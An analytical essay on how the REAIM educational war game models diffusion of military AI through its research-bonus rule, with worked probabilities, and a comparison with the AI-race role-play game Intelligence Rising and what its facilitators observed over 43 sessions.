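# Diffusion in military AI races: how one side's success and joint research change the odds for others

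## The REAIM war game and its research rule

The REAIM war game is a teaching game about artificial intelligence (AI) in war. Players take the parts of rival states, companies and armed groups, and some of them can pay for research into new military AI. A die roll determines whether a research project succeeds, and the odds depend partly on what the other sides have done. Each other side that has already developed the capability adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. If two or more sides research it together, the chance rises by another 10 points, regardless of how many take part. The chance of success cannot exceed 80%.

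The prior-developer bonus, added for each earlier developer, quantifies diffusion, which is the spread of a capability, or of the knowledge needed to build it, from those who have it to those who do not. In a race that works this way, a leader's success also makes the followers' work easier. The joint-research bonus is small and is added once for working together. It is the same size as the bonus for one earlier developer.

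Ivo de Nooijer and Diederik Stolk write in *REAIM War Game*, the magazine-style rulebook for players, that they developed the game for educational purposes at the request of the Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence. They made it for the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the two ministries organised in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. Some 2,000 delegates from governments, business, universities and civil society attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), and the government representatives among them agreed on a joint call for responsible development and use of military AI. Seoul hosted the second summit in 2024 and A Coruña, in Spain, hosted the third in February 2026, according to *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026) by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies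 (HCSS), a research institute.

De Nooijer and Stolk want the game to help players, whom they expect to be students, better understand what AI can and cannot do for a military and think about the consequences of using it. Teaching how arms races unfold is not one of their stated aims, and the research rule takes up one short paragraph of a 47-page booklet.

### How the game runs

The REAIM war game takes 24 to about 50 players and lasts at least four hours, according to *REAIM* (Stolk and de Nooijer, 2023), a one-page sheet for the wargaming conference Connections 2023.

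The players divide into eight factions. Two are states, the Republic of Korbash and the Kingdom of Idaska, which have the world's two largest economies and have been at odds for years. Two are companies. Schiller Inc., based in Korbash, ships cargo, drills for oil and makes weapons technology. ALGOR, based in Idaska, sells phones, electric cars and an app that nearly everyone uses. The other four are a group of international aid and campaign organisations, a drug cartel called Los 24s, an insurgent movement called the Arctic People's Liberation Front, and a hacker collective called 4L4K4Z4M (pronounced "alakazam"). Each faction has its own objective. For instance, the aid organisations want an international agreement on military AI, and the insurgents want a sovereign state.

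The game is played on three boards at once: Sago, a city state of about 20 million people; New Guigo, an Arctic region rich in oil and minerals; and cyberspace. It has three turns, each representing six to twelve months of events. After each turn, the clock jumps forward several years (three to five, according to the designers' sheet) so that players meet increasingly advanced AI. A full game covers roughly a decade.

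A turn has two phases. In the planning phase, factions collect money and units, bargain with each other, and carry out research. They then place their units on the boards and hand in written orders for cyberspace. In the execution phase, they act on those plans. A faction announces an order, the other players argue over why it should work or fail, a facilitator uses the arguments to set its chance of success, and a die roll determines whether it succeeds. A team called Game Control oversees the game, and one of its seven members only manages research.

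The game has 26 kinds of AI capability, each with three levels. In targeting, for example, a level I AI picks out targets from a given class in an assigned area. At level II it can do so in contested surroundings such as a cluttered city, and at level III it also chooses the area and selects targets as the situation changes. A faction must have level I of a capability before it can research level II. Factions can research only level I in the first turn, levels I and II in the second, and all three in the third.

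Korbash and Idaska begin with the same 16 level-I capabilities, so neither state starts with a lead in AI. The hackers start with the most capabilities, 22, and the insurgents with the fewest, four.

### One research project, step by step

Suppose that in the second turn Idaska wants its drones to fly as a swarm. Its starting list doesn't include the first level of swarming, in which squad-level controllers direct individual drones and take instructions from controllers above them. A player from Idaska's central government goes to the Game Control table and pays for a project, at the price shown on the Player Aid, a summary sheet that players get on the day. The research manager sets a target number, and Game Control rolls a ten-sided die. The project succeeds if the roll is at or below the target, with the 0 face counting as ten, the worst roll. A target of 4 therefore gives a 40% chance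 of success, and each 10-point bonus raises the target by one.

A project's base chance is its chance of success before any bonus. De Nooijer and Stolk put success rates between 40% and 80% but don't say what determines where in that range a project starts. Presumably the research manager judges how hard the project is. The 80% cap applies after both bonuses, so two of the die's ten faces always mean failure, and a project that starts at the cap gains nothing from either bonus.

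The wording of the prior-developer bonus is also ambiguous in the swarm example. The bonus counts factions that have "already developed" the capability. ALGOR, the aid organisations and the hackers hold level-I swarming when the game begins, but none of them researched it during play, and two of the three are not allowed to do research. Idaska's project gets 30 extra points if holding a capability is enough, which raises a base chance of 40% to 70%, and no extra points if only research during the game counts. Either reading is possible, though the first would be easier to apply at the table because the research manager keeps a list of which factions have *access* to which capabilities. It is also unclear whether two factions that succeed together count afterwards as one earlier developer or two.

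Research uses the simplest die roll in the game. For an order on one of the boards, the margin matters. A roll well under the target brings side benefits, a roll well over it brings harm, and a 0 can lead to a second roll and a serious mishap. De Nooijer and Stolk leave these effects out of research, where a project either works or fails. No faction ends up with a half-working system, or with one that works in the laboratory but fails in the field, and a failed project does nothing to help the next attempt.

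Only the two states and the two companies may do research. In the first turn, the printed income tables give the companies, Schiller and ALGOR, 15 units of funds each and the states nothing, so only the companies can fund research unless a state persuades someone to lend or pay it money. By the third turn the companies receive 25 each and the states 15.

The cartel, the insurgents, the aid organisations and the hackers have to get new capabilities some other way, in practice by trade or theft. For a trade, one person from each faction goes to Game Control, the granting side shows its capability card, and Game Control registers the recipient. The granting side keeps the capability too, because access lasts for the rest of the game. A faction doing research must reach level I before level II, but a faction that acquires level II through trade or other means gets level I too.

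De Nooijer and Stolk list theft as a source of capabilities but give no separate procedure for it. The obvious way to steal them is through an order in cyberspace, and of the four factions that cannot do research, only the hackers may submit one. The background story also suggests this role for the hackers. The insurgents sometimes receive AI capabilities through them, and Korbash's critics accuse it of having once paid the hackers to steal Idaska's state secrets.

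### What the prior-developer bonus stands for

The rulebook gives no reason why an earlier developer should help a later one. But separate rules cover trade and theft, each of which transfers a complete capability, so the bonus must represent all the other ways a side's own research can benefit from someone else having finished. Real developers can benefit in at least six such ways, which differ considerably.

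The easiest thing for rivals to learn from a working system is that the problem can be solved, and a developer that uses its system in public cannot hide this. That knowledge helps them get money for the work and keep going after a failure. The system may also show which general approach succeeded.

Papers, patents, manuals and released code can describe a method in enough detail for others to repeat it, although the developer chooses what to release and can stop. A rival who buys, captures or salvages hardware can take it apart and copy the design, but may not learn how the maker produced the parts. Spies can obtain secrets such as plans, test results or source code, and the developer may never learn what it lost.

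Technology also spreads when people move. An engineer who changes employer or country takes what she knows with her, including much that nobody wrote down. Tacit knowledge is the know-how that people and organisations hold but documents and blueprints do not carry, such as which test results to distrust, or which step in a procedure goes wrong when someone follows the instructions to the letter. Someone who steals a blueprint or captures a machine still has to rediscover this knowledge. Where a technology depends heavily on it, a follower can have the complete plans and still be years behind.

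Trade is the sixth route. It belongs here as well as in the game's bargaining phase because sellers often provide less than the finished capability, such as components, a licence or a training course. Unlike in the other routes, the seller gets paid. In economics, a spillover is the part of one side's research result that benefits another side without payment. Publication, espionage and unlicensed copying all produce spillovers, but a sale at full price is diffusion without a spillover.

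De Nooijer and Stolk treat all these routes alike, using a flat 10 points per earlier developer. Counting developers makes decent sense for espionage, hiring and trade, because three developers offer three places to spy on, three staffs to recruit from and three possible sellers. It makes much less sense for proof that development is possible, since the first success provides nearly all of that proof. If proof were the main route, the first developer should count for many points and later ones for almost none.

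The flat rate also doesn't depend on who the earlier developer is. ALGOR shares all its data with Idaska's government, yet a success by ALGOR helps Idaska no more than a success by Korbash, Idaska's main rival. A faction that keeps its new capability secret gives the others the same 10 points as one that announces it. The bonus is also the same for software that fakes a video and for a code-breaking system that needs a quantum computer. Timing doesn't change it either. If Korbash succeeds in the first turn and Idaska tries in the second, several years have passed, and 10 points looks like a cautious estimate of what might leak out in that time. But if Idaska tries right after Korbash succeeds in the same planning phase, the wording doesn't stop it from getting the same bonus immediately.

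The exact figure of ten percentage points means little, because it is the smallest step a ten-sided die allows. A designer who wanted earlier success to help somewhat, and wanted students to work out the effect in their heads, would have chosen it whatever the historical evidence looked like. The designers' substantive claims are that earlier success helps, that it helps more with each additional developer, and that joint research helps once, regardless of the number of partners.

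### Having a capability and being able to use it

Both bonuses affect the chance of developing a capability, which the game partly separates from using it. A capability card does nothing on the Sago and New Guigo boards until a player writes its code on the back of a unit, and units have limited room. A group of soldiers or insurgents can carry one capability, an aircraft two, an armoured vehicle three and a ship four. The code stays hidden until the player reveals it, and the player must then argue to the facilitator that the capability helps with the action. The hackers start with more AI than anyone else, but they have no units to put it on and can act only in cyberspace.

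Real armed forces usually need more than room on a vehicle to adopt a new technology. They also need adoption capacity, which is the money, skills and organisational change required to use a technology they can obtain. They have to train operators, maintain equipment, rewrite procedures and persuade officers who built their careers on the old way of doing things. The game leaves out almost all of this. A faction can buy a capability early in the planning phase, write the code on a unit a few minutes later and field it the same turn, and it works as well for that faction as for the one that invented it.

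This limits what the prior-developer bonus could show, even if it were accurate. A follower might well find a system easier to build because others had built it first, but still take years to use it militarily. In the game, the spread of knowledge and the change in the balance of forces nearly coincide, though they are separate events.

### Evidence from play

There is some evidence of plans to play the game. Three weeks before the summit, HCSS's *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare session at the RE-AIM Summit, The Hague* invited students to enrol in a war game about AI and machine learning in war. The invitation did not name the game, but this is very probably the one. The Government of the Netherlands' *Diverse programme international summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) announced a student hub and a fictional scenario made specially for the summit, but did not mention a war game. The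 designers' sheet for Connections 2023 suggests that they also offered the game to professionals. Connections UK held its conference that September at the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, with a games fair on two of the three days.

No published record of a session, at the summit or later, has surfaced, so there is no data on how many projects players started, how often they chose to research jointly, or whether anyone held back to let a rival go first. The rule is a design choice for teaching, not a finding. De Nooijer and Stolk describe the whole game as fiction that draws on widely available open-source information, and they cite no study for the 10 points, the once-only joint bonus or the 80% cap. Even a complete set of results would mostly show how students respond to the rule once they know it. Evidence from actual weapons programmes is needed to tell whether a follower gains from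 a leader's success, and by how much.

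## What the rule does to players' odds and choices

The whole research rule fits into one formula. Call a project's base chance B, in percent. Let n be the number of other factions that have already developed the capability, and let j be 1 if the project is joint and 0 if it isn't. Then:

chance of success = the smaller of 80 and (B + 10n + 10j)

De Nooijer and Stolk give a range of 40% to 80% but don't fix B within it. The research manager may choose a figure for each project, or every project may start at 40% and rise only through bonuses, since four earlier developers take a project from 40% exactly to the cap. With a fixed start, the research manager could easily set every target number from a list of who has access to what.

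A base chance of 40% leaves the most room below the cap for the bonuses. At 70%, a single bonus is enough to reach the cap, and at 80%, neither bonus raises the odds.

| Earlier developers | Chance alone, base 40% | Average attempts needed | Chance if joint, base 40% | Chance alone, base 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2.5 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 60% | 1.67 | 70% | 80% |
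| 3 | 70% | 1.43 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.25 | 80% | 80% |

The average number of projects a faction needs to succeed is one divided by its chance of success on each project, or 2.5 at the base chance of 40%. This assumes that the faction can keep funding new projects and that nobody else succeeds in the meantime. Each earlier developer adds 10 percentage points to a follower's chance, but the first reduces the average by half a project and the fourth by less than a fifth of one. Four earlier developers together halve the average to 1.25 projects, the largest reduction the rule allows.

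The bottom row has a problem because only four factions may do research, so no faction can face more than three others that developed a capability by researching it. If "already developed" covers only research during play, a project that starts at 40% can't go above 70%. Two partners also reach at most 70% (40 + 20 + 10), because only two other researching factions could have gone before them. The 80% cap would then never matter. Designers can add a cap just to be safe, but this one makes more sense if some projects start above 40%, or if factions that merely hold a capability count as well.

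### Waiting for a rival

The prior-developer bonus gives players only a weak incentive to let a rival try first. Suppose Idaska has money for one attempt, and Korbash will try for the same capability in turn 2. If Idaska also tries in turn 2, its chance of success is 40%. If it waits until turn 3, there is a 40% chance that Korbash has succeeded, which raises Idaska's chance to 50%, and a 60% chance that Korbash has failed, which leaves it at 40%. Idaska's overall chance is therefore 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 40%, or 44%. The gain from waiting is just four percentage points because Idaska gets the bonus only if Korbash succeeds.

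Raising the chance of success from 40% to 44% is a small gain for waiting a turn in a three-turn game. A capability gained in turn 2 is available in two execution phases, while one gained in turn 3 is available in only one. Trying early therefore gives Idaska 0.8 turns of use on average (40% of two turns), and waiting gives it 0.44. Waiting is better only if having the capability in turn 2 is worth less than a tenth as much as having it in turn 3. That could be true if, for instance, Idaska plans to use it in one decisive operation at the end.

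Idaska's chance of success after waiting rises somewhat with more rivals, averaging 52% if all three of the other researching factions make one attempt each at the same time. Even with enough earlier developers to raise that chance to the 80% cap, Idaska would average 0.8 turns of use, the same as from trying immediately. Waiting is therefore never the better choice when both turns matter equally.

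If Idaska can afford an attempt in each turn, it has even less reason to hold back. Say both states try in turn 2, and whichever of them failed tries again in turn 3. Each state then has the capability by the end with a probability of 66.4%, made up of 40% from the first try and 60% × 44% from the second. Without the bonus the figure would be 64%. The second attempt adds 24 points and the bonus adds 2.4. (Idaska could do slightly better by saving both attempts for turn 3, at 68.4%, if unspent funds carry over between turns, which de Nooijer and Stolk don't settle. It would then have nothing new to use in turn 2.)

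The bonus has a larger effect on which sides end up with the capability. When both sides have two tries, the chance that neither succeeds is 13% with or without the bonus, because the bonus does nothing until one side has succeeded. The chance that both sides end up with the capability rises from 41% to 46%, and the chance that only one does falls from 46% to 41%. If one side succeeds in turn 2 and the other gets a single attempt in turn 3, the leader has a 50% chance of remaining the only side with the capability, compared with 60% without the bonus.

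A game of three turns is too short for the bonus's average effect to show up in play, and one die roll matters much more than the bonus does. If the game went on indefinitely with one attempt per turn, a follower would need two tries on average to catch a single leader, compared with 2.5 without the bonus. A turn plus the time jump after it represents between three and a half and six years, so saving half a try would cut the leader's lead time by roughly two or three years, which is not trivial for a weapon.

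The rule's wording allows a success to help the next project within the same planning phase. If it works this way, a faction can wait without losing a turn, contrary to the assumption so far, by letting others go to the Game Control table first. With a base of 40% and one attempt each, the first faction in the queue has a 40% chance of success, the second 44%, the third 48.4% and the fourth 53.2%, each chance being 1.1 times the one before. The best strategy would then be to wait until everyone else had rolled, which is presumably not what the designers wanted students to learn. If all four factions saw this, nobody would go first. A research manager could avoid the problem by counting only developments from earlier turns, or by collecting all the projects and rolling at the end of the phase.

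### Researching together

De Nooijer and Stolk say that joint research adds 10% once, but they don't say how a joint project works otherwise. The natural assumption is that the partners pay for one project between them, Game Control rolls one die, and all of them get the capability if it succeeds. If so, sharing a result that the partners would otherwise have pursued separately matters more than the extra 10 points.

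This example assumes two factions, no earlier developer and a base of 40%. The separate projects in the first column happen at the same time, so neither helps the other.

| | Two separate projects | One joint project, bonus removed | One joint project under the rule | Up to two joint attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both get the capability | 16% | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| Only one gets it | 48% (24% each) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
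| Neither gets it | 36% | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| A given side gets it | 40% | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| Average number of projects paid for | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Even without the bonus, merging two projects into one leaves each side's own chance of success at 40% and halves the cost. It also lowers the chance that anybody succeeds from 64% to 40%, because there is one attempt instead of two. The bonus raises this to 50%, so separate projects would still be better if the only goal were for the capability to exist as soon as possible.

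The comparison understates the benefit of cooperation, though, because the partners have spent only half as much. If they put the saved money into a second joint attempt whenever the first fails, both have the capability 75% of the time. Without the bonus, it would be 64%. Each side's chance rises from 40% to 75% for no more than it would have spent alone, and 24 of those 35 percentage points come from sharing.

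A faction that joins a shared project gives up its 24% chance of being the only one with the capability, but it also removes an equal chance of being the only one without it. How much each matters depends on the faction. Let s be the value to one side of both having the capability, a the value of having it alone, and l the harm when only the rival has it. Two separate projects are worth 0.16s + 0.24a − 0.24l to that side, and one joint project is worth 0.5s. Even before counting the money saved, the joint project is better unless a exceeds l by more than about 1.4 times s. If falling behind hurts about as much as getting ahead helps, the a and l terms cancel out and the joint project is clearly better.

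The argument for sharing is much weaker for capabilities whose s is close to zero. Codebreaking might be one, if the other side can break your codes just as well. Korbash and Idaska each have dominance over the other as their first objective (the rulebook actually gives Idaska the objective of dominating Idaska, evidently a slip), so their players may well treat most capabilities this way. Schiller, a company, wants profit and new markets, and it loses little if Korbash can also fly a drone swarm. The small bonus is therefore more likely to bring together a state and a company, which were barely competing already, than the two rivals whose race the game is about.

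Because the bonus comes only once, a third partner doesn't improve the odds. It does cut each partner's share of the cost from a half to a third, if they split it equally, and it gives one more player the capability. Two partners with enough money have no reason to admit a third unless they want it to have the result. De Nooijer and Stolk don't say how partners must divide the cost, so a company could gain 10 points by taking in a state that pays nothing.

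### Who can pay, and what they start with

Income determines which players can act on these changes in the odds. The states have nothing to spend in turn 1, and over the whole game each state receives 30 in funds while each company receives 60. The gap in research money is probably smaller, because the companies also spend their funds on business investments, the only units they can put on the boards. States cannot buy these investments, so they can spend all their funds on research and deals. It is unknown how many projects these sums would buy.

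So the companies move first and the states follow, but the companies can't get very far ahead in turn 1. Only level I can be researched then, and each of the 26 level-I capabilities already has at least two holders when the game begins, so all research in turn 1 is catching up. If starting capabilities count towards the bonus, much of it is also easy. Schiller lacks seven capabilities, and with a base chance of 40% it would have an 80% chance on six of them and 70% on the seventh, swarming.

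Both states lack the same ten. A state's chance of researching them in turn 2, if there have been no transfers by then, depends heavily on what "already developed" means. The table uses a base of 40%. Its last column counts only the holders that are allowed to do research, on the assumption that the others got their copies from someone else.

| Level-I capability | Held at the start by | Chance if every holder counts | Chance if only researching factions count |
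|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | Schiller, hackers | 60% | 50% |
| Command and control | Schiller, ALGOR | 60% | 60% |
| Swarming | ALGOR, aid organisations, hackers | 70% | 50% |
| Urban management; production management | Schiller, ALGOR, hackers | 70% | 60% |
| Cyber defence; logistics; manufacturing | Schiller, ALGOR, cartel, hackers | 80% | 60% |
| AI development | Schiller, ALGOR, aid organisations, hackers | 80% | 60% |
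| Language | Schiller, ALGOR, aid organisations, cartel, hackers | 80% | 60% |

If starting capabilities don't count, every figure in the last two columns becomes 40%. How the rule is read can also change which project a state should pick. Swarming has better odds than command and control if every holder counts, but worse odds if only researching factions do. The cap lowers the chance only for language, where five holders would otherwise bring it to 90%.

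Under the more generous reading, the hackers alone would, oddly, add 10 points to almost any level-I project that a state or company starts, because they hold 22 of the 26 capabilities. One could argue that software in the hands of a criminal collective has probably leaked already, but that argument would be implausible for the aid organisations and their swarming drones.

The companies' head start in command and control also carries over to level II. At level I, the AI uses intelligence, traffic and sensor data to work out where an enemy is concentrating. At level II, it plans and synchronises operations. Both companies can try for level II as soon as it opens in turn 2, with a 40% chance of success. A state needs level I first. If it makes one attempt at each level, its chance of reaching level II is 60% × 40%, or 24%, at twice the cost. That chance falls to 16% if the companies' starting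 capabilities don't count towards the bonus, so the bonus makes up less than half of the state's disadvantage.

### Grants of access

Players have no good reason to research those ten capabilities one by one, because a faction that has a capability can grant others access to it. A grant always works and requires no die roll or payment to Game Control, whereas even the best research project fails one time in five. Stolk and de Nooijer list collaboration first among the ways teams can improve their AI, ahead of investment and hostile action, and these numbers support that order.

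Two pairs of players can nearly complete level I by trading their starting capabilities. Schiller holds nine of the ten capabilities that Korbash lacks, and Korbash holds six of the seven that Schiller lacks. If they exchange everything in turn 1, both have 25 of the 26, with only swarming missing. ALGOR has nine of the ten that Idaska needs, and Idaska has eight of the nine that ALGOR needs, so the same exchange would leave both missing only camouflage. Each pair would then have the one capability the other lacks, and a swap between the two camps would complete level I for everyone before anyone had paid for a project.

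Korbash would need about 12 projects on average to research those nine capabilities alone if every starting holder counts, and more than 22 if none does. It cannot afford even one project in turn 1. The background story also makes the trade plausible, because Schiller has already made large concessions to Korbash on sharing data and technology, and Korbash relies on Schiller for smart weapons.

ALGOR may be harder to persuade, because one of its two objectives is to lead in AI research and sell the results at a profit, and the prior-developer bonus indirectly reduces that profit. Suppose ALGOR alone has developed a new capability and Idaska wants it. Idaska could instead do the research itself, which takes 2.5 projects on average without the bonus and two with it. If Idaska cares only about the average cost, it won't pay more than those projects would cost, so the bonus cuts ALGOR's best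 price by a fifth. If four factions have the capability, Idaska would need only 1.25 projects on average, and the sellers may also undercut each other, since a seller keeps the capability and loses only exclusivity. A buyer in a hurry would pay more, because research can fail and a failure in turn 3 is final.

If everyone with access to a capability counts as an earlier developer, ALGOR has to be careful about whom it sells to. When only ALGOR has a capability, Korbash has a 50% chance of developing it. If ALGOR then sells copies to the cartel and the aid organisations, that chance rises to 70%. Every sale makes the remaining customers less dependent on ALGOR. On the stricter reading, sales to factions that cannot do research have no such effect.

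Grants also let two factions share results without joint research, by running separate projects and promising that whoever succeeds will grant the other access. If both keep their word, both have the capability 64% of the time. If they take turns and stop at the first success, they run 1.6 projects on average. Two joint attempts raise the chance to 75% and take 1.5 projects on average, which is better but not hugely so. The main advantage of joint research may be that it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. The winner of a separate project already has the capability and a good reason to renegotiate, whereas both partners in a joint project get it from the same roll. Joint research in the game might be worth choosing for that reason even without a bonus.

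### Level III and what the rule leaves out

The prior-developer bonus barely helps with the most advanced capabilities. Level III opens in turn 3, the last turn, so nobody can have researched it in an earlier one. A faction can get the bonus only if a rival that has already reached level II succeeds at level III a few minutes earlier in the same turn. A rival that makes one attempt at level II in turn 2 and, if that works, one at level III in turn 3 has a 16% chance of reaching level III. Letting that rival go first raises a faction's own chance from 40% to 41.6%. Joint research still adds its full 10 points, so at level III it helps about six times as much as letting a rival go first.

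Level II opens in turn 2, so turn 3 is the only turn in which a follower can build on a capability that was new to the game in an earlier turn. Each new capability therefore has only one turn in which the bonus can help it spread. If the starting capabilities count toward the bonus, players will mostly get it at level I, where it helps them acquire things that nearly everybody already has.

The rule also doesn't make advanced research harder. In manufacturing, a level-I AI uses 3D printers to make parts, and a level-III AI can design artificial organisms, but with a fixed base of 40%, both have the same chance of success. Prices might reflect the difference in difficulty, or a research manager might give easy projects a higher base. The bonuses would then help most with hard projects and not at all with the easiest ones, because hard projects start further below the cap. This effect of the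 cap wouldn't imply that difficult weapons are the easiest to copy.

A leader cannot pay to stop its discovery from helping rivals, and the research manager could even reveal that the leader has the capability. If every project starts at 40% and the manager announces the target number before the roll, a player who hears a target of 6 for a solo project can work out that two other factions have the capability. This is useful because players keep the AI on their units hidden until they use it. If base chances vary, or if the manager keeps the target private, the player learns much less. Players who don't know what their rivals have achieved also can't tell whether waiting has improved their odds, and must rely on averages like the 44% for Idaska.

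Sybren Montessori, a student of military history who interviewed both designers about war games in 2022, sees an advantage in simple rules of this kind. *Simulaties en speelgoedsoldaatjes* (Montessori, 2024) argues that players of a physical game can see what the designer has simplified, whereas software hides it. It also quotes Peter Perla, a statistician who wrote a standard work on wargaming and who holds that a model's numbers are better treated as inputs to a game than as its results. On that view, the 10 points are meant to get students arguing about whether to share, sell or hurry, and converting them into a lead time in years does not produce a forecast.

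Montessori recommends replaying a game with small changes to find out which effects are more than chance. The research rule would be easy to test this way, with one group playing without the prior-developer bonus and another with a bonus of 30 points. The 30-point bonus would raise Idaska's chance after waiting from 44% to 52% and leave a leader only a 30% chance of still being alone after a rival's next attempt. If both groups bargained and spent in the same way, it would mean the bonus has little effect on how students play the race.

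## Intelligence Rising: a race game with secrecy and theft

No one seems to have played the REAIM game both with and without its bonus, but the published rules of a similar game, Intelligence Rising, contain no such bonus. In this role-playing game, governments and technology companies race to build very advanced AI. Its designers have published an account of 43 sessions. The two games differ in too many ways to isolate the bonus's effect by comparing them, but the account does show how players treat a rival's research when they can hide their own and steal other people's.

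*Intelligence Rising*, a web page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, traces the game to 2017, when CSER researcher Shahar Avin took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI that went badly. One of the game's purposes is to make radical change from AI, and the risks that come with it, feel more plausible to policy staff and students, so it is hardly a neutral test of how races go.

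### Teams, talent and dice

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version with fixed roles for eight players. Two play the president and defence chief of the United States, and two play their counterparts in China. The other four play the chief executives and AI lab heads of Alphabet, which owns Google, and Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Later sessions sometimes used Microsoft or Baidu. In March 2025, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reported that the game still typically had four teams, but the companies could be OpenAI or DeepSeek.

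A session lasts about four hours, and each round represents two years. Research follows a technology tree, a chart of the technologies a team needs before it can start on others. In the later online version, the tree has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex surroundings. The top level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team wins if it develops this AI safely, or if its military, cyber, diplomatic or financial strength stays far enough ahead of everyone else's for a full turn. Everyone loses if a team develops it unsafely or if global stability falls to zero.

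Each team has a limited amount of "talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power together. It divides this talent among projects every turn, and Avin and colleagues give each project one die per unit of talent. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of introductory slides for players, requires a team to assign all its talent every turn. A team therefore can't save talent while it waits for a rival to succeed, but it can work on products or safety and leave the basic research to others.

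The slides also show that actions are resolved with six-sided dice, which succeed on a 5 or 6. If research uses the same dice, each unit of talent has a one-in-three chance of success. The designers haven't published how many successes a project needs, and the number matters a lot.

| Units of talent on the project | Chance if one success is enough | Chance if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
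| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 6 | 91% | 65% |

Besides assigning talent, a team takes two free-form actions per round, such as hiring, lobbying, hacking or threatening war. At least one must be public. Teams commit to their choices without knowing the others', and a facilitator then resolves everything at once. Teams may also keep their research secret, in which case the facilitator tells them the result privately. Avin and colleagues included this option to see why an organisation would hide or publish a result, and what its rivals would do if they suspected secret work.

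### How one team's success reaches another

Neither the published rules nor players' accounts of their sessions mention a bonus for joint research or better odds for a team whose rival has already succeeded. These texts are summaries, so the facilitators' guide could still contain either rule.

A rival's success can still matter a great deal, because it can change which projects a team can attempt. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of several companies putting their talent into the most advanced AI after a breakthrough in basic research becomes public. Publication apparently opens the next step of the tree to everyone, although the followers still have to roll for it. The breakthrough may come from one of the teams, or the facilitator may decide to introduce it as an independent discovery from outside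 the game.

Theft is the other main route. A team with enough cyber power can try to steal a rival's research secrets, again rolling dice to determine the outcome. The designers liken these secrets to the weights of an AI model, the trained parameters that make it work. If the theft succeeds in the final turn, the thief may be able to complete the most advanced AI alongside its victim. A stolen secret can therefore be worth as much as an entire research programme, whereas a REAIM faction gets only 10 points from knowing that somebody else has finished.

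Leading can also make it harder for others to follow. One sample card in the slides, for a general language model, gives an extra unit of talent, presumably to the team that develops it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the talent rule with Alphabet's AI lab, DeepMind, in mind. Its breakthroughs were attracting more good researchers in 2019. In play, companies recruited from each other and favoured research that would let them do more research.

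Suppose two companies have four units each and a project needs only one success. Each company has an 80% chance of completing it. If one poaches a unit from the other, its chance rises to 87% and its rival's falls to 70%. The rival loses 10 percentage points, as much as a REAIM faction gains from an earlier developer's success. So where success draws talent away from competitors, it lowers a follower's odds instead of raising them as the REAIM rule does.

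Some offshoots of the game have even fewer fixed rules. *AGI development role playing game* describes a simpler five-round variant in which the game makers base each round's new scenarios on the groups' public and private actions, so the game makers decide whether one group's success helps another.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. The evidence comes from the three facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who all helped create the game. They were supposed to fill in a form after each session, but forms exist for only 17 games. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any games, prepared reminders from these forms. Each facilitator then listed his own observations, and the three sorted them into themes together. They mostly describe frequency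 with phrases like "often" and "in most games", so readers can't calculate rates from the study.

Races in Intelligence Rising tended to have several winners. More than one team often reached the top level on the final turn, so a lead held for much of the game could vanish at the end. Theft and public breakthroughs both contributed to this, and the game's format may have too. A team has no reason to hold anything back on the last turn, and a facilitator who announces an outside discovery helps the teams that are behind.

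Arriving together was dangerous because each team rolled separately for the safety of its system, and one unsafe system was enough for the story to end badly. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, two would both be safe 64% of the time, and three would all be safe only 51% of the time. Under the REAIM research rule, another faction's success may shift the balance of power, but it doesn't add a roll that could ruin the game for everyone.

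Espionage was widespread from the early rounds. Governments spied more than companies did, and both targeted intellectual property and the progress of rival projects. Some teams used older methods, such as bribing a competitor's staff. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, which left the research leader vulnerable. Players who had not secured their systems could find at the end that a rival also had the results of years of their work. Teams sometimes pooled their cyber power for defence, but an attack could still succeed on a good roll.

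Even when all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing each other. Secrecy protected a lead only until someone stole the research, and the study doesn't report how many secret projects stayed secret. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader, sometimes with military force, instead of trying to catch up. A rule about research odds can't capture this response to falling behind.

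Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and in those games at least one team with substantial research capacity usually defected. The facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it was keeping to the agreement or trying to break it, and breaking it was easier if the players had put little effort into verification. The better outcomes came from games in which players started building trust early and agreed on ways to check each other, as Avin and colleagues had also seen in the first sessions.

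Cooperation more often came about when a government took over a company or partnered with one. The Chinese government and its company tended to act as a single team, and their players spent most of their turns at the same table without being told to. American companies bargained harder and more often acted without their government's knowledge. This contrast should be treated with some caution because the players came mainly from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The facilitators also made nationalisation harder for the American team by requiring extra rolls for opposition in Congress or the courts, which helps explain why the Chinese team managed it more often.

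The authors acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. The same three people designed the game, ran it, interpreted it and wrote it up, and they exchanged lessons throughout, so their impressions aren't independent. The players were also an unusual group. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of effective altruists, a community with a strong interest in AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the games more realistic, but the players may equally have been acting out arguments about AI races that they already knew.

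Some findings also follow from the game's rules. The designers deliberately let companies get ahead of governments that don't regulate early, so a session in which this happens is weak evidence about real governments. The finding on theft is somewhat stronger because the rules allowed hacking but didn't require it. Still, it shows only that players with these goals and tools found stealing worthwhile. How well it worked depended on dice and the facilitator.

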